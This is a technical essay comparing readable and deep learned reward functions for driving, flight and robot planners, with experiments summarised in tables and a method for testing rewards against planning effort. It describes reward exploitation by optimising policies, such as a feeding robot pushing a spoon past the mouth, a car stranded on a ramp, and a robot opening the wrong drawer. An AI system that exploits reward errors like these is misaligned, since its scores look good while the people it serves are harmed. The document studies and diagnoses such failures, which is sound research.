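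The more candidates a planner scores, the more likely it is to pick one that its reward overrates. In this invented example, J has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 across candidates, and both rewards estimate J. The structured reward's errors have a standard deviation of 10. The deep reward's errors have a standard deviation of 5, except for one candidate in a thousand, which it scores at 120 although its J is 0. "Predicted" is the average score of the chosen candidate.

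| Candidates | Structured, predicted | Structured, J | Deep, predicted | Deep, J | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 67.7 | 63.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 82.0 | 65.5 | −2.2 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 107.6 | 29.0 | −43.9 |

With ten candidates, the deep reward performs better because its ordinary errors are smaller. With 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that the candidates include at least one that the deep reward badly overrates, and the planner then picks it. In the last two rows for the deep reward, the predicted reward rises while independently measured performance (J) falls, which is the warning sign. It is normal for the predicted reward simply to exceed J. For the structured reward, the gap grows from 10.9 to 22.9 points, yet the car drives better with each increase in the number of candidates.

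A deep reward may well have more of these rare, large errors, because a flexible function can take almost any value where it has no data. But the weighted sum in the truck example also made one when it favoured the close pass. If the two rewards in the table swapped error patterns, the structured reward would fail instead.

The planner's predictions can mislead it in the same way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned world model exploitable if it implies that one policy is better than another when the reverse is true. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the planner can choose from a large set of policies, and treats the exploitation of rewards as a special case. It also derives a planning horizon within which a planner can avoid a milder form of exploitation. So a test should vary both how far ahead the planner looks and how many candidates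 it scores.

### Accurate rewards that lead to bad behaviour

A reward can pass a held-out test and still have errors that show up when a planner optimises it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this with simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They took a well-trained policy, mixed in random actions at rates from 0 to 100 per cent, and had an oracle compare the resulting trajectories. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trained a policy on that reward for a million steps. Each pair of figures below gives averages over three training runs, first for this policy and then for one trained on the oracle's reward.

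| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Learned reward | Oracle's reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

On every task, the worse policy scores higher under the learned reward, so the problem is the reward rather than the policy search. More data did not reliably help. On the reaching task, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9 to 96.6 per cent and the success rate from 4 to 10 per cent, but the policy's reward under the oracle fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

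In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth shrinks along with the distance. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. This is an example of causal confusion, in which the reward depends on something that accompanied good behaviour in the data without making it good.

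A weighted sum of the same inputs would have done no better, since it can't reward a signed difference for being close to zero. But a reader could have seen from the weight on that difference that the reward pushed the spoon in the same direction on both sides of the mouth.

Tien and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes, using the EPIC distance to the oracle's reward (0 is a perfect match).

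| Hidden layers | Distance on the reward's training data | Distance on states reached during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Three of 256 units | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The larger network was closer to the oracle than the smaller one where it had data, but further from it in the situations the robot reached under optimisation. Policies improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. This supports the concern about flexible rewards, but neither network is interpretable, so the comparison measures the effect of size, not interpretability.

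Better features helped more than larger networks. On the scratching task, neither more data nor more capacity produced a good policy, but performance rose drastically when the researchers added a yes-or-no input for whether the robot had scratched the itch. On the reaching task, removing inputs that the oracle ignored, such as joint speed, also helped a great deal. A team can make both changes to a structured reward too.

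### Readable rewards that leave something out

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote by hand nine plausible substitutes for known true rewards in four simulations: road traffic, Covid restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then trained increasingly capable policies on the substitutes, mainly by increasing the policy's parameter count by two to four orders of magnitude. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as capability grew. In four of those cases, the policy's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

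In one traffic simulation, the true reward depended on commute time, and the substitute reward used average speed. Small policies let a car merge onto a highway, while large ones stopped it on the ramp so that the cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 28 metres per second if one car merges at 25, and at 30 if that car stays stopped on the ramp. The average speed across all 21 cars is 27.9 metres per second with merging and 28.6 without, so leaving one driver on the ramp indefinitely earns a higher reward. A designer could do this calculation before training, but only if they had thought of the case where a car never merges.

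Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In the Atari game, one substitute rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and larger policies generally scored better on both that reward and the true one. The usual warning sign did not always appear either. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic policy choose its acceleration more precisely, the substitute reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. A positive correlation between the two rewards is also a poor safeguard, because in most cases it was present even after the policy had learned to exploit the substitute.

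PDMS, the rule-based driving score, can fail in the same way when it serves as a reward. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) further trained a released driving planner, first to imitate human driving and then to maximise PDMS. Its score for planned trajectories rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but in a closed-loop test its success rate fell from 82.2 to 78.1 per cent and its collision rate rose from 4.4 to 12.2 per cent.

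The researchers traced the problem to how the car uses its plans. PDMS scores the whole trajectory, but the car drives only the first part before planning again. Going slightly too fast at the start hardly affects the score, but the car repeats the error in every cycle. If each half-second segment added 0.2 metres per second of excess speed, the car would be going 2 metres per second too fast after five seconds.

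Zhu and colleagues then applied the same score to the driving produced by repeated planning, and added a term that kept changes in speed close to the human range. The success rate rose to 95.2 per cent. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the added term. The improvement still shows that a team can read every term of a reward and overlook a mismatch between what the reward evaluates and what the car does.

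### When success and a specific failure rise together

A robot can exploit errors in a learned reward even as its success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a network that assesses from camera images whether a robot has completed the instructed task. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. When the reward came instead from the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

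The researchers then tested the policies on a real robot, with 120 trials for each kind of policy. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3 per cent of trials before training, 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training with the simulator's record.

Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, with an AUC of 0.85. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures, its AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Most other failures scored low, so opening the wrong drawer was an improvement according to the reward. A formula describes the effect for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour:

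new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

A smaller β weakens the penalty and so strengthens the optimisation. Suppose success scores 0.7, opening the wrong drawer 0.65 and any other failure 0.1.

| β | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Wrong-drawer failures first rise and then fall as optimisation increases, so a test at a single level could miss them. The formula also gives a check that needs no training. An evaluator runs the initial policy, sorts the results by outcome, and looks for any failure that scores higher than the outcomes it could replace. On a block-stacking task with three block arrangements, Luo and colleagues used this check to predict which arrangement would cause trouble. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked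 the wrong block from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two.

These results don't show that a structured reward would have avoided the problem, because the simulator's record also uses exact positions that a camera can't supply. A short program that names the drawer wouldn't reward opening a different one if its tracker identified the drawers correctly.

### Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

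Exploitation is not the only risk on a new road. The data may leave open what the reward should be there. Suppose every demonstration shows a driver following another car at 25 metres per second, usually 50 metres behind it. Two rewards could explain this:

A = −|gap − 50|

B = −25 × |gap / speed − 2|

Suppose reward function A rewards a distance of 50 metres to the car ahead, and reward function B rewards a time gap of two seconds. At 25 metres per second, both functions give each candidate the same score, so no number of demonstrations or comparisons at that speed can separate them. On a new road where traffic moves at 35 metres per second, A still rewards a distance of 50 metres but B rewards 70, so they lead to different actions.

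| Gap at 35 metres per second | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 0 | −14.3 |
| 70 metres | −20 | 0 |

A car stays 1.4 seconds behind the car ahead under reward A and the full two seconds behind under reward B. A reader can predict the behaviour at the new speed from either formula, but can't tell from the data which formula is right. With a neural network, the behaviour may depend on the random seed used in training.

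Rawat and Rust call this the identification problem. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with the whole set of rewards that fit the data. For a perfect demonstrator, the set contains every reward under which no other behaviour scores higher. For an imperfect one, the demonstrated behaviour may fall short of the best by up to a stated margin ε. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set, and is certain to do so if

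ε < α / n

where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of the new demonstrator's time spent outside them. If n is 100 and α is 0.2, ε must be below 0.002, on a scale where the rewards of all state-action pairs add up to 1. The set may also shrink when this condition fails. In the driving example, further hours at 25 metres per second leave both rewards in the set, while a good driver at 35 would rule one of them out.

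A structured form also narrows the choice, by excluding rewards it can't express. This may help when there is little data. When Xu and colleagues replaced FLORA's reward program with a transformer trained on the same five demonstrations, the correlation between the learned ranking of attempts and the simulator's ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.60. With the gripper and objects shifted by 40 centimetres, the correlations were 0.57 for the program and 0.52 for the transformer, so the program's advantage shrank from 0.20 to 0.05.

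The program also depended on varied demonstrations. On a lever-pulling task, its ranking correlation in shifted positions was 0.92 when the demonstrations covered the full range of positions, and 0.17 when they covered an eighth of it. In familiar positions, the correlation was about 0.9 in both cases, so testing only there would have missed the problem.

### Running the test

The test needs both trained rewards, a planner and an independent J:

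1. Freeze both rewards and choose a set of scenarios to use at every level of effort.
2. Increase the planning effort in steps, such as 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 candidates, and go at least ten times beyond what the car will use.
3. At each step, record the predicted reward of the chosen trajectories, J, and the rate of each serious type of failure.
4. Repeat the steps on new roads, then with less friction, denser traffic, and moved or degraded sensors. Change one condition at a time before combining any.
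5. For each condition, plot predicted reward and J against effort for both rewards.

Each list of candidates should include every candidate from the shorter lists. The highest predicted reward for a given situation then can't fall as the list grows unless there is a bug. For an optimiser, effort means the number of iterations and starting points. For reinforcement learning, it means the number of training steps and the size of the policy. The two rewards have different scales, and it helps to rescale each one so that an average random candidate scores 0 and the human driver's trajectory scores 1. At least one full set of simulated runs should be done without the safety filter.

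New conditions often make driving harder whatever the reward, so it helps to compare each learned reward with an oracle. Suppose that on ice J falls from 85 to 75 with the oracle, from 76 to 66 with the structured reward and from 80 to 60 with the deep reward. The structured reward stays 9 points behind the oracle, so its whole drop comes from the harder driving. The deep reward goes from 5 points behind the oracle to 15, and G changes from 4 to −6.

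The evaluator also has to make sure that the test measures the reward. Even with a perfect reward, a car may slide off an icy road if its planner assumes the road is dry. Running the test with and without the correct friction in the planner separates planner errors from reward errors. A policy trained with reinforcement learning must be retrained under the new friction, because otherwise the test measures whether the old policy still works. The choice of test conditions matters too, since the faulty CartPole rewards in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* failed only when the cart started near the edge of the track.

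| Predicted reward | J | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises or levels off | Ordinary overrating | Check each type of failure separately |
| Rises | Falls | The planner exploits the reward | Inspect the trajectories with high scores and low J |
| Stays level | Falls | The planner finds worse behaviour with the same score | Inspect what changed between effort levels |
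| Stays level | Stays level | The search is complete or stuck | Score the human trajectories with the reward |

The planner's search failed if it could have chosen a human trajectory with a higher predicted reward than the one it chose. If the planner's trajectory has the higher predicted reward but a much lower J than the human one, the reward is wrong.

J can also be misleading if the simulator has a bug. Some of Pan and colleagues' Atari policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce behaviour that looks physically impossible.

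On the road, J may rarely be available, and automatic detectors are not yet a reliable substitute. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, and each had an AUC below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks.

A team that finds exploitation can limit the planning effort to the range where J still rises, or correct the reward. Penalising the policy for leaving the training data made performance worse when Tien and colleagues tried it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a hand-written reward and uses preferences to correct it. On the kind of benchmark tasks that Pan and colleagues introduced, this worked substantially better than learning a reward from preferences alone. After any correction, the team should repeat the test on scenarios it didn't use to find the fault, with the planner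 free to search for new faults.

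## Results from simulated flight and robots

Few experiments have measured how much performance drops when the reward function is interpretable, and most of those also changed the inputs or the training method. The best-controlled experiment described here used a flight simulator, where Bewley and colleagues trained trees and neural networks to judge how well a fast jet was flying.

### Three tasks for a fast jet

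Each flight lasted 20 to 25 time steps of about one second each. In the Follow task, the aircraft had to turn round and join a second jet flying straight in the opposite direction. In Chase, it had to keep its distance from a jet that turned at random, hold that jet in view and stay above a safe altitude. In Land, it approached a runway from a random altitude and angle.

An oracle stood in for a pilot and compared pairs of flights. Each reward function was trained on 1,000 of these comparisons among 200 flights and used the same 30 named features, such as distance, roll angle and thrust. The network had three hidden layers of 256 units each, with about 140,000 parameters in total. The final trees had about 20 leaves.

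Both kinds of reward used the same planner. At every time step, it sampled 20 sequences of ten actions and predicted their results with a learned model of the aircraft. It then kept the five sequences with the highest reward and sampled 20 more close to them, for ten rounds of sampling in all. The planner evaluated only about 200 sequences per time step, so the results may not hold for a planner that evaluates more.

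The table gives the median oracle regret ratio over ten repeats, where 0 means performing as well as flights planned with the oracle and 1 means performing the same as random flying. The gap is the tree's ratio minus the network's, so it is G as a fraction of the difference in performance between oracle-planned and random flights.

| Task | Network | Tree | Gap | Tree with the older split rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
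| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.062 |

The network did better than the tree on every task. On a scale where random flying scores 0 and planning with the oracle scores 100, the tree scored 12 points lower than the network on Follow, 7 points lower on Chase and 3.6 points lower on Land.

The last column shows how much the results depend on the way the algorithm searches for a tree. The older rule grouped time steps from flights with similar estimated returns. Replacing it with the rule described earlier removed 58 per cent of the gap on Follow, 55 per cent on Chase and 25 per cent on Land. A better search might remove more, since the algorithm still added one split at a time and used the same penalty per leaf for all three tasks.

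The gaps are also uncertain. During reward learning, the interquartile ranges of the tree and network runs overlapped on Chase and Land. Comparing the best of the ten runs instead of the medians gives gaps of 0.067 on Follow, 0.040 on Chase and 0.041 on Land. The Follow gap is much smaller by this measure.

A regret ratio is hard to translate into differences a pilot would notice. Bewley and colleagues plotted 500 flights for the best run of each reward. On Follow, flights using the tree reward looked almost identical to those using the network reward, despite the 0.067 gap in regret ratio. On Chase, the aircraft using the tree reward dropped below the safe altitude in 8 of 500 flights. An average can hide such failures, so comparing safety would require the same count for the network.

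The trees predicted preferences better on two of the tasks, Follow and Land, but did not produce better flights. One likely reason is that predicting a preference only requires ranking two complete flights correctly, while the planner has to choose between similar actions at every step.

### Why the largest gap says little about readability

The oracle for Follow was

R = −(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × up error)

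where the closing speed is negative when the aircraft are getting closer, and the up error is the angle between their upward directions. All three quantities are among the 30 features. A weighted sum with three nonzero weights could therefore represent this oracle exactly, and anyone could read it. Had training recovered those weights, the regret ratio would have been about 0, the same as the network's, and G would have been about zero.

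Bewley and colleagues compared the network only with two versions of the tree, not with a linear reward. A tree fits this oracle poorly because it has to approximate a steady slope with steps. If a tree has thresholds at distances of 20 and 40, an aircraft at 39 gets the same reward as one at 21, although the oracle puts them 18 points apart at every time step. If all 20 sampled action sequences keep the aircraft between those thresholds and the other features don't separate them, they all get the same reward, and the planner cannot single out the ones that close the distance.

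The gap of 0.120 on Follow therefore reflects the tree's shape and the search for it. It isn't the price of readability as such.

Neither of the other oracles is linear in the features. The score from the Chase oracle peaks at a distance of 20 and drops in a step of 100 points below the safe altitude. The Land oracle combines sloping penalties with several steps, such as one for touching the ground before the runway. But none of the three oracles multiplies one feature by another, so an additive model, which learns one curve per feature, could represent all of them exactly. It would need three curves for Follow, four for Chase and 13 for Land.

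With perfect training and unlimited data, the best readable reward would have matched the oracle on every task. The experiment could therefore measure how much performance this kind of tree loses, but it couldn't have found a loss common to all readable rewards. A real pilot might accept a steep bank at high altitude but not near the ground, a preference that no additive model can express.

This also casts doubt on Bewley and colleagues' suggestion that the gap shrinks as the true reward becomes more complex. There are only three tasks, and the regret ratio measures each one on a different scale. The linear task also suits a tree least. Adding a weighted sum and an additive model to the same experiment would help separate these explanations.

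### What the researchers found inside one tree

The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves. It correctly learned the safe altitude of 50, and the researchers could trace why. The leaf for lower altitudes contained 30 time steps from four flights. In 49 comparisons, the oracle chose between one of these flights and a flight that had visited the neighbouring leaf above the threshold but not the low leaf. It preferred the second flight every time.

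The tree had not learned the ideal distance. Its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so an aircraft 43 units away could get the same reward as one at the ideal 20, although their oracle scores differ by 23 points. Another leaf was based on a single time step from one of the best flights, and gave a high reward for being more than 73 units away.

This tree produced slightly better flights than the oracle, with a regret ratio of −0.011, although someone who found these faults would probably expect poor flying. The tree also penalised the aircraft for falling further behind, which the oracle ignores, and the researchers suspect that this helped the planner. An engineer can find a real error in a readable reward and still misjudge how much it matters, so running the planner before and after a correction is worthwhile.

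### Less data, more mistakes and a different learner

The researchers repeated the comparison with fewer preferences, fewer flights and less reliable oracles, using five runs for each setting. Neither reward did much worse with a quarter of the preferences or a quarter of the flights. Performance dropped noticeably only when the oracle gave the wrong answer in more than about 20 per cent of comparisons. Both rewards also performed well when the oracle gave less weight to the early part of each flight.

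The networks still outperformed the trees in most of these tests, but their average advantage across the three tasks tended to shrink under harder conditions. The exception was how well the rewards ranked whole flights when the oracle made random mistakes. This pattern fits the argument that limited data hurts flexible models more, but five runs per setting are too few to measure the effect precisely.

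The random mistakes fell mostly on pairs of flights that were nearly equal, as the preference model assumes, so the test doesn't cover a pilot who consistently overlooks a factor such as g-force.

In an earlier version of the study, Bewley and colleagues replaced the planner with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy by trial and error. On Follow, it needed about 50,000 flights to match what the planner achieved in 200. The tree with the older split rule seemed to do best with short training but did worst with long training. They tested this on only one task, but the result suggests that the ranking of rewards can depend on when training stops.

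### Grid worlds with a hidden rule

An older experiment isolated the effect of the reward function's form more cleanly, but on much simpler tasks. In 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues fitted a weighted sum, a Gaussian process and a neural network to the same demonstrations, using the same features. A Gaussian process predicts the reward of a state from the rewards of similar states.

Their Objectworld task uses a grid of 32 by 32 squares scattered with coloured objects. A square has a positive reward if it is within three squares of the first colour and two of the second, a negative reward if it is close only to the first, and no reward otherwise. The demonstrator followed the best policy but took a random action 30 per cent of the time. The researchers measured how much value a policy lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one, on both the training grids and new ones.

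The weighted sum could not capture the rule. The Gaussian process did well with few demonstrations, but the network needed more to match it. When the researchers added irrelevant colours, the network showed signs of overfitting on new grids.

A deep reward clearly beat a weighted sum on this task, but a decision tree with three leaves could represent the true rule exactly. The tree would test whether the first colour is within three squares and, if so, whether the second is within two. In earlier work by other researchers, a method that learns logical combinations of features matched the Gaussian process on the same task. The result therefore shows a limitation of linear rewards, not of interpretable rewards in general.

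The network was also tiny, with two distances as input, two hidden layers of three units each, and 25 parameters in total. A tree with 20 leaves has 39 numbers, counting its thresholds and rewards. A patient person might be able to work through such a network, so this hardly compares a readable reward with an unreadable one.

The second task, Binaryworld, was harder. Every square is red or blue, and the reward depends on how many of the nine squares in its neighbourhood are blue. Four blue squares give a positive reward, five give a negative one, and any other number gives none. The network learned this reward well, while the Gaussian process needed more demonstrations and the weighted sum failed. The method based on logical combinations also did poorly, because it would have needed a separate rule for each of the 512 possible colour patterns.

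Adding the number of blue squares as a feature removes the difficulty. A tree then needs only four leaves, one each for fewer than four, exactly four, exactly five and more than five. The network's advantage was that it could learn the count without having it as a feature. In a real project, an engineer who suspected such a pattern could add the missing feature to the readable reward and measure the gap again.

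### One learned feature for each driver

Adding a small network to a weighted sum is less drastic than replacing the sum. Katz, Maleki and colleagues tried this in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* with 15 licensed drivers, who compared pairs of short trajectories for a simulated car. The readable reward had four hand-coded features, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding a collision. The extended reward added a fifth, computed by a network with 100 hidden units.

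The network took the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car as input. The hand-coded features depended on almost the same information, so the main change was in the function computed from these inputs. Each person answered 100 questions for training and validation and another 75 for the test.

The extra feature improved predictions of preferences for 14 of the 15 people, by 2 to 21 per cent. With 75 test questions, a 2 per cent gain for one person could easily be due to chance. But if the feature made no difference, the probability of predictions improving for at least 14 people would be only about 1 in 2,000.

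Some of the gain may come from the extra training. For each person, Katz and colleagues trained the extended reward 40 times and kept the five versions that did best on the validation questions, but the weights of the readable reward came from a single fitting process.

Plots of the learned feature suggest what the hand-coded features lacked. For one driver, the learned feature's value peaked when the car pointed straight down the road and fell quickly to its minimum on either side. The hand-coded heading feature fell more gradually, so it penalised facing backwards more than facing sideways. A hand-coded curve with a sharper peak would be just as readable and might capture part of the improvement.

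The researchers then picked the highest-scoring of 10,000 trajectories for each driver. The readable reward gave almost the same trajectory for everyone except one person who had often preferred driving backwards. The extended reward gave more varied trajectories, and by visual inspection, all but one stayed on the road and avoided collisions. The exception was for the driver whose choices the readable reward had predicted best, and for whom the extra feature had not helped. A team could avoid this outcome by keeping the readable reward whenever the extended one does no better on validation questions.

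The study didn't measure driving performance or whether the drivers preferred their personalised trajectories, so it is evidence of a gap in predicting preferences, but not of a gap in performance.

### Walking robots and the choice of weighted sum

Experiments on simulated walking and running robots show how much results can depend on the choice of interpretable reward. In 2024, Baimukashev and colleagues compared several weighted-sum rewards with a network trained by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. This method trains the network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses it as the reward.

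The table gives average returns under the true reward, which favours moving forward with little effort. The weighted sum of selected products had 10 to 20 terms built from the robot's state variables.

| Robot | Weighted sum of state variables | Weighted sum of selected products | Network | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,923 | 5,514 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 1,157 | 3,108 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
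| Hopper | 1,222 | 2,110 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
| Ant | 1,681 | 2,236 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

G is positive for three of the four robots when measured against the plain state variables, at 341, 699 and 67 points. It is negative for all four when the selected products are used instead, ranging from −250 for HalfCheetah to −3,425 for Ant. The products add no information to the state variables, so choosing better terms was enough to reverse the sign for three robots.

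These figures don't prove that readable rewards produce better walking. The weighted sums and the network were trained with different algorithms, and the method for selecting products also used some poor trajectories as examples of non-expert behaviour. The experiments used only three random seeds, and for HalfCheetah and Hopper, the difference between the network and the plain weighted sum is well within the spread of the results. For Ant, the network's return was even lower than that of randomly chosen features (−777), which suggests that its training failed.

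The network was also small, and Baimukashev and colleagues argue that the adversarial method needs more data to perform well. The result might be different with more demonstrations or a larger network.

The experiment also tested whether a person could change the behaviour by editing the formula. Doubling the weight on HalfCheetah's forward speed raised its average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving the weight lowered it to 0.09. The speeds varied a lot within each setting, but the averages moved in the expected direction. The rest of the formula is harder to edit because the value of forward speed also depends on products with several other state variables.

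### Correcting the features in plain language

Recent work on readable rewards focuses more on the inputs. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) keeps the reward as a weighted sum but lets a person correct its features in ordinary language. If someone tells a robot carrying coffee not to spill it on a laptop, a language model can add a feature for the distance to the laptop, broaden it to all electronic devices and remove a feature that no longer matters. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

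Some experiments used small grids in which a robot had to avoid things such as hot kitchen appliances. The score ran from 0 for the worst possible trajectory to 1 for the best. An earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the robot lacked a feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow.

A reward with a fully readable function lost 41 per cent of the available range because its inputs were wrong. In the flight experiment, the largest median loss from using a tree was 12 per cent, on a scale that starts at random flying rather than the worst possible flight. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a team should check its features before blaming the form of the reward.

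The paper compares only methods for choosing features, so its results don't give a value for G. A deep reward with the same inputs might not have helped. For example, if the only feature is the robot's distance to the stove, no function of that feature can reliably keep the robot away from a kettle.

### From grid worlds to cost maps

After the grid worlds, researchers applied deep inverse reinforcement learning to maps of real terrain. Vijayakumar, Atmanand and Somayajula (2024) summarise this work in *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel*. The three grid-world researchers and two new colleagues trained a network to turn raw sensor data from city streets into a map with a reward for each location. In 2018, Yanfu Zhang and colleagues extended this approach to off-road vehicles. Their network combined a map of the surroundings with the vehicle's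 motion to predict its path more accurately.

These steps changed both the inputs and the function. Images and laser scans can contain ruts, slopes or vegetation that a short list of features leaves out, so better predictions could come from this extra information rather than from the network's function. Zhang's extension mainly adds information to a reward that was already a deep network. To measure G on such terrain, a team would have to train a weighted sum and a network on the same map layers, such as slope, roughness and height.

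Vijayakumar and colleagues used a similar network to dock a simulated boat. Four of eight bays were occupied, and the boat had to reach the nearest free one. The network learned from 500 trajectories and was tested on 50 others. The paper's results are example maps in which the likely paths lead towards an empty bay. It gives no score and does not compare the network with a readable reward.

Such a comparison would have been easy to add, because the network's inputs included named map layers for obstacles, the goal and the boat's past path. The "expert" was a path-planning algorithm rather than a human captain, and such algorithms normally look for a short route without collisions. A weighted sum of a few layers might have explained the expert's behaviour as well as the network did.

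### Short programs and visual rewards for robot arms

In the most recent comparison for robot arms, Xu and colleagues tested FLORA, their system that learns a short reward program from five demonstrations. They used eight simulated tasks and three tasks with a real arm, which were inserting a peg, opening a box and unscrewing a light bulb. They report that FLORA tracked progress and ranked attempts better than reward models that take images as input, and that robots learned faster with it. The same program also worked without retraining when the objects moved, the camera viewpoint changed or a different object replaced the original.

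This comparison changed the inputs as well as the function, because FLORA's program receives tracked positions instead of images. A person or an object detector first marked the regions to track in a reference image. Giving a network the same positions would also have removed much of the visual variation from its inputs.

Comparing the program with a transformer trained on the same tracked points better isolates the effect of the function. The program ranked attempts clearly better than the transformer in familiar positions but only slightly better in shifted ones, so FLORA's ability to cope with new positions may owe more to its inputs than to the program.

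Xu and colleagues contrast the five demonstrations FLORA needs for a new task with the more than 200 hours of demonstrations a visual reward model needed for tasks such as folding a T-shirt. Needing so few demonstrations from the user is a practical advantage, but the count excludes the large datasets that others had already used to train the language model and vision networks FLORA relies on.

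## Results from driving

Some driving researchers have changed only the reward inside one planner, which is close to what measuring the performance gap, G, requires. Others have compared whole planners that differ in much more than their rewards. The whole-planner results are better known and include the longest road tests, but the cause of a difference is easier to identify when only the reward changes.

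### Separate and interacting features in DriveIRL

The last step of DriveIRL's scorer is a weighted sum. Before that step, a small network turns each of the six groups of features into a list of numbers, and an attention layer adjusts each list using the other five. Another network reduces each list to a single score. The reward is

r(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ is the score for feature group i and wᵢ is its learned weight. Without the attention layer, each score would depend only on its own group, and the reward would be an additive model of the six groups. With it, the score for jerk may also depend on the distance to the vehicle ahead, so the label "jerk" no longer describes everything the score measures.

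Phan-Minh and colleagues compared this scorer with two alternatives. One kept the feature groups separate until the sum, and the other fed every feature into a single network. They used each scorer to drive through 1,000 replayed scenarios, apparently without the safety filter.

| Scorer | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Collision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups interact through attention | 0.925 | 0.840 | 0.988 | 0.001 |
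| Groups stay separate | 0.900 | 0.784 | 0.964 | 0.018 |
| One network on all features | 0.816 | 0.715 | 0.922 | 0.009 |

The single network could combine the features in any way, but it had the lowest scores for safety, comfort and progress. Letting the groups interact through attention raised the safety score by 0.025 compared with keeping them separate, and the collision value fell from 0.018 to 0.001.

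It isn't clear whether the collision value is a share of scenarios or of time steps. The paper's appendix defines it by whether the car hit a vehicle in front of it, excluding rear collisions because replayed cars can't brake for a car that drives more slowly than the human did. But the main text describes the metrics as averages over the duration of the scene. If the value is a share of scenarios, the car hit a vehicle in 1, 18 and 9 scenarios with the three scorers. If it is a share of time steps, 0.018 means 900 time steps in collision, since each scenario has 50, and these could come from as few as 18 scenarios or as many as 900.

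The definition fits a share of scenarios better. On that reading, the 95 per cent interval is about 11 to 28 collisions per 1,000 scenarios for the scorer with separate groups and 0.03 to 5.6 for the one with attention. The choice of scenarios is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between them. The difference between the scorer with separate groups, at 18 collisions, and the single network, at 9, is less certain. The p-value is 0.12 if the two never crashed in the same scenario, and 0.004 if the scorer with separate groups also crashed in all nine scenarios where the single network did.

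These intervals don't cover variation between training runs. The scorers also differ in more than whether the features interact. The paper labels both alternatives as fully connected networks, while the original also has a recurrent layer that processes each feature group in time order. Such details can greatly affect safety. When Phan-Minh and colleagues kept the attention layer but stopped rescaling the inputs, safety fell from 0.925 to 0.880, nearly twice the loss from separating the groups.

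Leaving out a feature worsened the results even more. Without the time-to-collision feature, the collision value rose to 0.055, three times the value with separate groups. Comfort fell to 0.697 without the feature that links a planned trajectory to the car's last second of motion.

The scorer with separate groups is only partly readable. Maximum jerk and maximum lateral acceleration are single numbers, so an engineer could plot a curve of what each contributes to the reward. The other four groups combine several numbers or several moments in time. Phan-Minh and colleagues didn't test a weighted sum of the features themselves, so their experiment measures the benefit of one kind of interaction rather than the gap between a readable reward and a deep one.

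The experiment also left little room for any reward to do much better than another. In a separate test on six-second plans, always picking the candidate closest to the human's path scored 0.984 for safety and 0.880 for comfort, compared with 0.968 and 0.851 for DriveIRL's own choices. The dataset excluded lane changes, and in 29 per cent of its scenarios the human driver's car never moved, leaving few chances for two rewards to favour different plans.

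### A hand-written cost map and a learned one

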